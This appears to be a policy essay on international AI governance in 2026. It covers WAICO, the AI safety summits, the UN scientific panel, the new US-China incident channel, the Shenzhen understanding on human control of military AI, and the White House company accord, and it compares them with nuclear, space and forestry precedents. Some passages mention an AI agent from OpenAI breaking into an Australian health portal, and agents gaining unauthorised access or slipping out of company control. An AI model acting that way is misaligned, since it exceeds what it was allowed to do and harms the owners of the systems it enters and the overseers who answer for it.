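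WAICO is better placed to cover China's most capable systems, since China is a member and has ratified the agreement. But membership restrains Chinese companies only if the agreement, or a later decision under it, contains rules for them to follow. WAICO's published functions could lead to such rules indirectly. If members agreed on safety standards and refused to buy AI that did not meet them, Chinese developers would have good commercial reasons to comply, much as banks care about the non-binding standards on money laundering. There is no sign so far that WAICO's members plan to do this.

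WAICO's support for open-source AI could make the most dangerous capabilities harder to control, because no treaty can recall a model after people have downloaded it. But open models greatly help countries that cannot afford to train their own, and this is probably the main attraction for many members. An organisation that spreads AI can coexist with one that limits the most capable models, since the IAEA does both jobs for nuclear technology. WAICO's founders describe it as spreading AI, but not limiting it.

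## What governments and companies have agreed without a treaty

The United States has not ratified the Council of Europe convention or joined the Shanghai organisation, so neither treaty binds the country with the most advanced AI companies. Most of what it has accepted on AI since 2023 is non-binding: summit declarations, understandings with China and a pledge that six American companies signed at the White House. Nearly all of these have precedents, some of which led to treaties and some of which were used instead of one.

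### Summits and a UN panel

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and three more have followed.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | An international scientific report on AI safety; plans for public testing institutes in Britain and the United States |
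| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | Safety commitments by 16 companies, one of them Chinese |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | A fund for AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Voluntary schemes to widen access to AI |

None of the declarations creates a legal duty. At Bletchley Park, governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to work together, but they did not promise to pass any particular law. At the Seoul summit, companies made the most definite promises. They agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. But each company sets its own level and decides whether a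 model has reached it.

The closest precedent is probably the four nuclear security summits that President Obama began in 2010. Their communiqués were also non-binding, but many governments arrived with promises that others could check. Ukraine, for example, promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium and had shipped out the last of it by 2012. Leaders at the summits also pressed governments to ratify an amendment to the treaty on protecting nuclear material, which entered into force in 2016, almost eleven years after its adoption. Governments have rarely brought such specific promises to the AI summits.

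AI100, a Stanford University project that reviews AI's effects on society, sharply criticised the results in a report of 10 November 2026. According to Kommersant, it found that summits and declarations were appearing piecemeal, had no legal force and did not influence behaviour, and that discussion had shifted from safety to economic benefits. The criticism of that shift seems fair, but the criticism of the summits and declarations is slightly harsh, since the Bletchley Park summit gave governments a shared scientific report and encouraged several of them to set up institutes that test models.

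In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two standing forums, a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy. The dialogue lets governments, companies and researchers exchange views but cannot impose duties on them. Its first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. Both forums deal only with non-military AI. Even so, when the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, the United States voted against them.

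The AI panel is modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose first report in 1990 helped governments agree on a climate convention two years later. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard to disown. The AI panel can work faster, as it showed with its September brief on loss of control, but governments can more easily dismiss conclusions they dislike.

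### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are on their second attempt at official talks about AI. They agreed to the first in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024 with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries before the new talks, and says the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration.

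According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the Geneva talks as another way to steady its whole relationship with the United States, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported plans for the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office. Before they took place, the Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urged the two governments to agree on how to define urgent safety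 concerns.

At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes the same two items and a planned memorandum between the two armed forces on crisis communication. An incident involving a military AI system might therefore go through a separate channel.

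### A hotline without a definition

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The real hotline was a teleprinter, which Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to install. Eight months earlier, during the Cuban missile crisis, urgent messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken many hours to arrive. The two governments called their agreement a memorandum, but it was binding and took effect the day they signed it.

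Berkowitz also points out that nobody has said which AI incidents would justify using the new channel, or what each side would tell the other. The 1963 memorandum had the same gap, since it provided a link "for use in time of emergency" without defining an emergency. Kennedy and Khrushchev hardly needed a definition, because each could decide for himself when to write and had officers who would tell him if his own missiles were involved. But an AI incident may begin inside a company, and the government that should send the warning may not know about it.

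The memorandum was much more specific about practical matters. An annex set out the cable route, the equipment and the coding, and each government had to deliver messages promptly to its leader. By contrast, Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, was still asking in a November message to AFP what an "incident" was and who would sit at each end of the AI channel.

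A better precedent for the missing definition is a binding agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971. It obliged them to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. They had set up a hotline eight years earlier, but without a rule about when they must use it. An AI channel meant to give early warning of incidents needs such a rule from the start.

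Experts who spoke to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, differed on which incidents would trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese health portal, as OpenAI's agent did to one in Australia, the incident would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

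Triolo also said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably technical staff to handle the reports. The weaker of the two countries' reporting rules would therefore limit how well the channel can work.

Even if a warning gets through, the government sending it would have to persuade the other that an AI agent inside the other's infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government would do this. In 1963 a leader could at least promise to restrain his own forces, but a government whose company has lost control of an agent may be unable to say what the agent will do next.

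A government can also refuse to use a hotline. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two ministries had had a telephone link since 2008.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had said he expected the two countries to use their new dialogue to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

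After the meeting, Bessent also told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would look like or when the two governments would negotiate them.

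The Chinese readout, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's risks and keep AI under human control. He does not mention military decisions or guardrails. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that the White House had not published its own readout by 20 November.

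| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington, September:** name of the talks | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Trump's term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects" the American wording |
| **Shenzhen, November:** human control | Humans must be involved in military decisions | AI should always remain under human control |
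| Next step on AI | "Joint guardrails" | More communication and coordination |
| Form of the Shenzhen account | Spoken remarks by Trump and Bessent | Written readout |

The disagreement over the name is mostly harmless, since Beijing's polite wording, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, neither accepts Trump's term nor contradicts him. The difference over military decisions matters more, because the Shenzhen understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Both governments included the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons in their written accounts, so either could later quote the other's account.

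Some agreement on the subject probably exists, because American delegates told the autonomous weapons conference in Geneva that week that the two leaders had discussed it. Its scope is less clear, and Bessent's wording changed within a single interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A drone that picked out and destroyed a single truck by itself would break the first rule but probably not the other two.

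"Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who switches on a system in the morning is involved in everything it attacks that afternoon. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions stay with people. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

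The rivalry continued throughout. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new American rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the two presidents met. Rivalry does not necessarily conflict with setting up an emergency line, which is most useful between governments that distrust each other. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline during an arms race.

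### The argument over global governance

Trump's "joint guardrails" would involve only two governments, and his administration opposes anything wider. He told the UN General Assembly in September that Washington would resist any "globalist scheme of control" on AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Irish Times reported both statements.

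The American case is partly about competition and partly about the technology's benefits. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump estimates that the United States leads China by at least a year and explains, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." At the Shenzhen summit, he said he would not permit rules that "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", VOA reports.

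Competition is a good reason to refuse to share model weights or training methods, but a weaker reason to refuse common safety tests or incident reports, which would reveal much less and would also apply to Chinese companies. Chan even thinks Trump's confidence in the US lead makes him more willing to talk. The administration objects mainly to giving other countries a say over AI, not to government control as such, since it used export controls this year to make Anthropic suspend two models.

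China's position sounds like the opposite. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for "a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", with institutions to protect peace and security. He also attacked Pax Silica, an American project to make AI and chip supply chains less dependent on China, and said every country should be free to choose whose AI it uses.

China may well mean this, but so far it has had to give up very little for its position. A framework based on consensus would give China a veto. While the United States refuses to negotiate, China can support a framework without having to say which limits or inspections it would accept. It abstained in October on the resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, and it has not endorsed the Call for Control. A country that is behind also has an ordinary interest in rules that would slow the leader.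 American diplomats could find out how serious the offer is by asking China to accept inspections of its own data centres, but the United States would then have to accept inspections too.

### Companies that sign for themselves

On 29 September, four days after Xi left Washington, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

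President Biden's White House had obtained such promises before, announcing voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies in July 2023 and from eight more that September, according to a fact sheet on Longterm Wiki. The external auditor could improve on those pledges, provided it sees the most capable internal models and can report problems to someone outside the company.

Other industries have gone further. In 2010 private security companies began signing an international code of conduct, and an association of governments, companies and campaign groups has overseen it since 2013. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing brands signed a binding safety contract with trade unions. Two unions took brands to arbitration under it, and one brand settled for $2.3 million. Companies can therefore accept enforceable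 duties without a treaty, but the AI companies chose a form of agreement that avoids them.

The companies have also been invited to speak in diplomatic forums. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on 23 September. The Council has long been able to invite anyone it considers competent to inform it, though briefers have no vote. A co-founder of Anthropic addressed it in July 2023. In September 2026, OpenAI also called for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing threat information, which is close to what Trump and Xi agreed days later.

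In the 1960s, states found another way to deal with private companies. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. They compromised in Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes a state internationally responsible for its national activities in space even when a company carries them out. The state must also authorise and continually supervise the company. The United States is therefore responsible for SpaceX's space launches, even though SpaceX has signed no treaty.

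Under a similar rule for AI, Australia would not have had to show that the American government had directed OpenAI's agent or known about the break-in. Australia would still have had to show that the break-in violated international law, unless the treaty also made states liable for the damage their companies' agents cause. Space law has such a rule for damage on the ground.

The rule would be harder to apply to AI. Rocket launches are few and conspicuous, whereas a company might train a model in one country, rent computers for it in a second and sell it to a customer who runs it in a third. Space law offers a partial answer, since a state is liable for damage if it launched the object, paid for the launch or provided the territory, and several states can be liable together. An AI treaty could likewise hold both the developer's country and the host country liable.

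Political resistance would be a bigger obstacle than drafting. In 1967 hardly any private companies operated in space, so the United States was taking on a small responsibility. With AI, it would be accepting responsibility for one of its largest industries. A voluntary accord is attractive to the government because it can claim credit for the companies' promises without having to answer to other countries when the companies break them.

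### First steps or substitutes

Two precedents support the view that these arrangements are early steps towards treaties. In 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents. Governments largely ignored them until Chernobyl, then used them as a basis for the 1986 convention on early notification. In 1989 two UN agencies set up a voluntary scheme that let countries refuse imports of certain hazardous chemicals and pesticides, and in 1998 states turned it into a binding convention.

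Forests are the best counterexample. Governments failed to agree on a forest convention at the 1992 Rio summit, so they adopted a statement of principles with "non-legally binding" in its title. In 2007 they adopted another non-binding instrument, and there is still no global forest convention. Countries with large tropical forests resisted outside control over a resource they were using to develop, much as the United States now resists outside control over AI.

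The voluntary schemes for accidents and chemicals contained procedures that governments could test and then write into law, while the forest principles were mostly general aims. In this respect, the AI summit declarations look more like the forest principles. The White House accord does contain procedures, but Congress would be the natural body to make them binding, so the accord is more likely to lead to an American law than to a treaty.

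The channel between Washington and Beijing has the best chance of becoming a treaty, because each government would benefit from the other's warnings, but that chance is still modest. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, suggested on a panel covered by VOA that September's results may already be near the limit of what the relationship allows. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The channel could also lapse after Trump's term ends in January 2029, as the Geneva talks did when the presidency changed hands.

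Officials could still draft a short agreement on notification now, defining an incident and setting a deadline for reporting it, even if neither president is ready to sign. If a serious accident then changed their minds, the two governments would have a text to start from, as the IAEA's members did in 1986.
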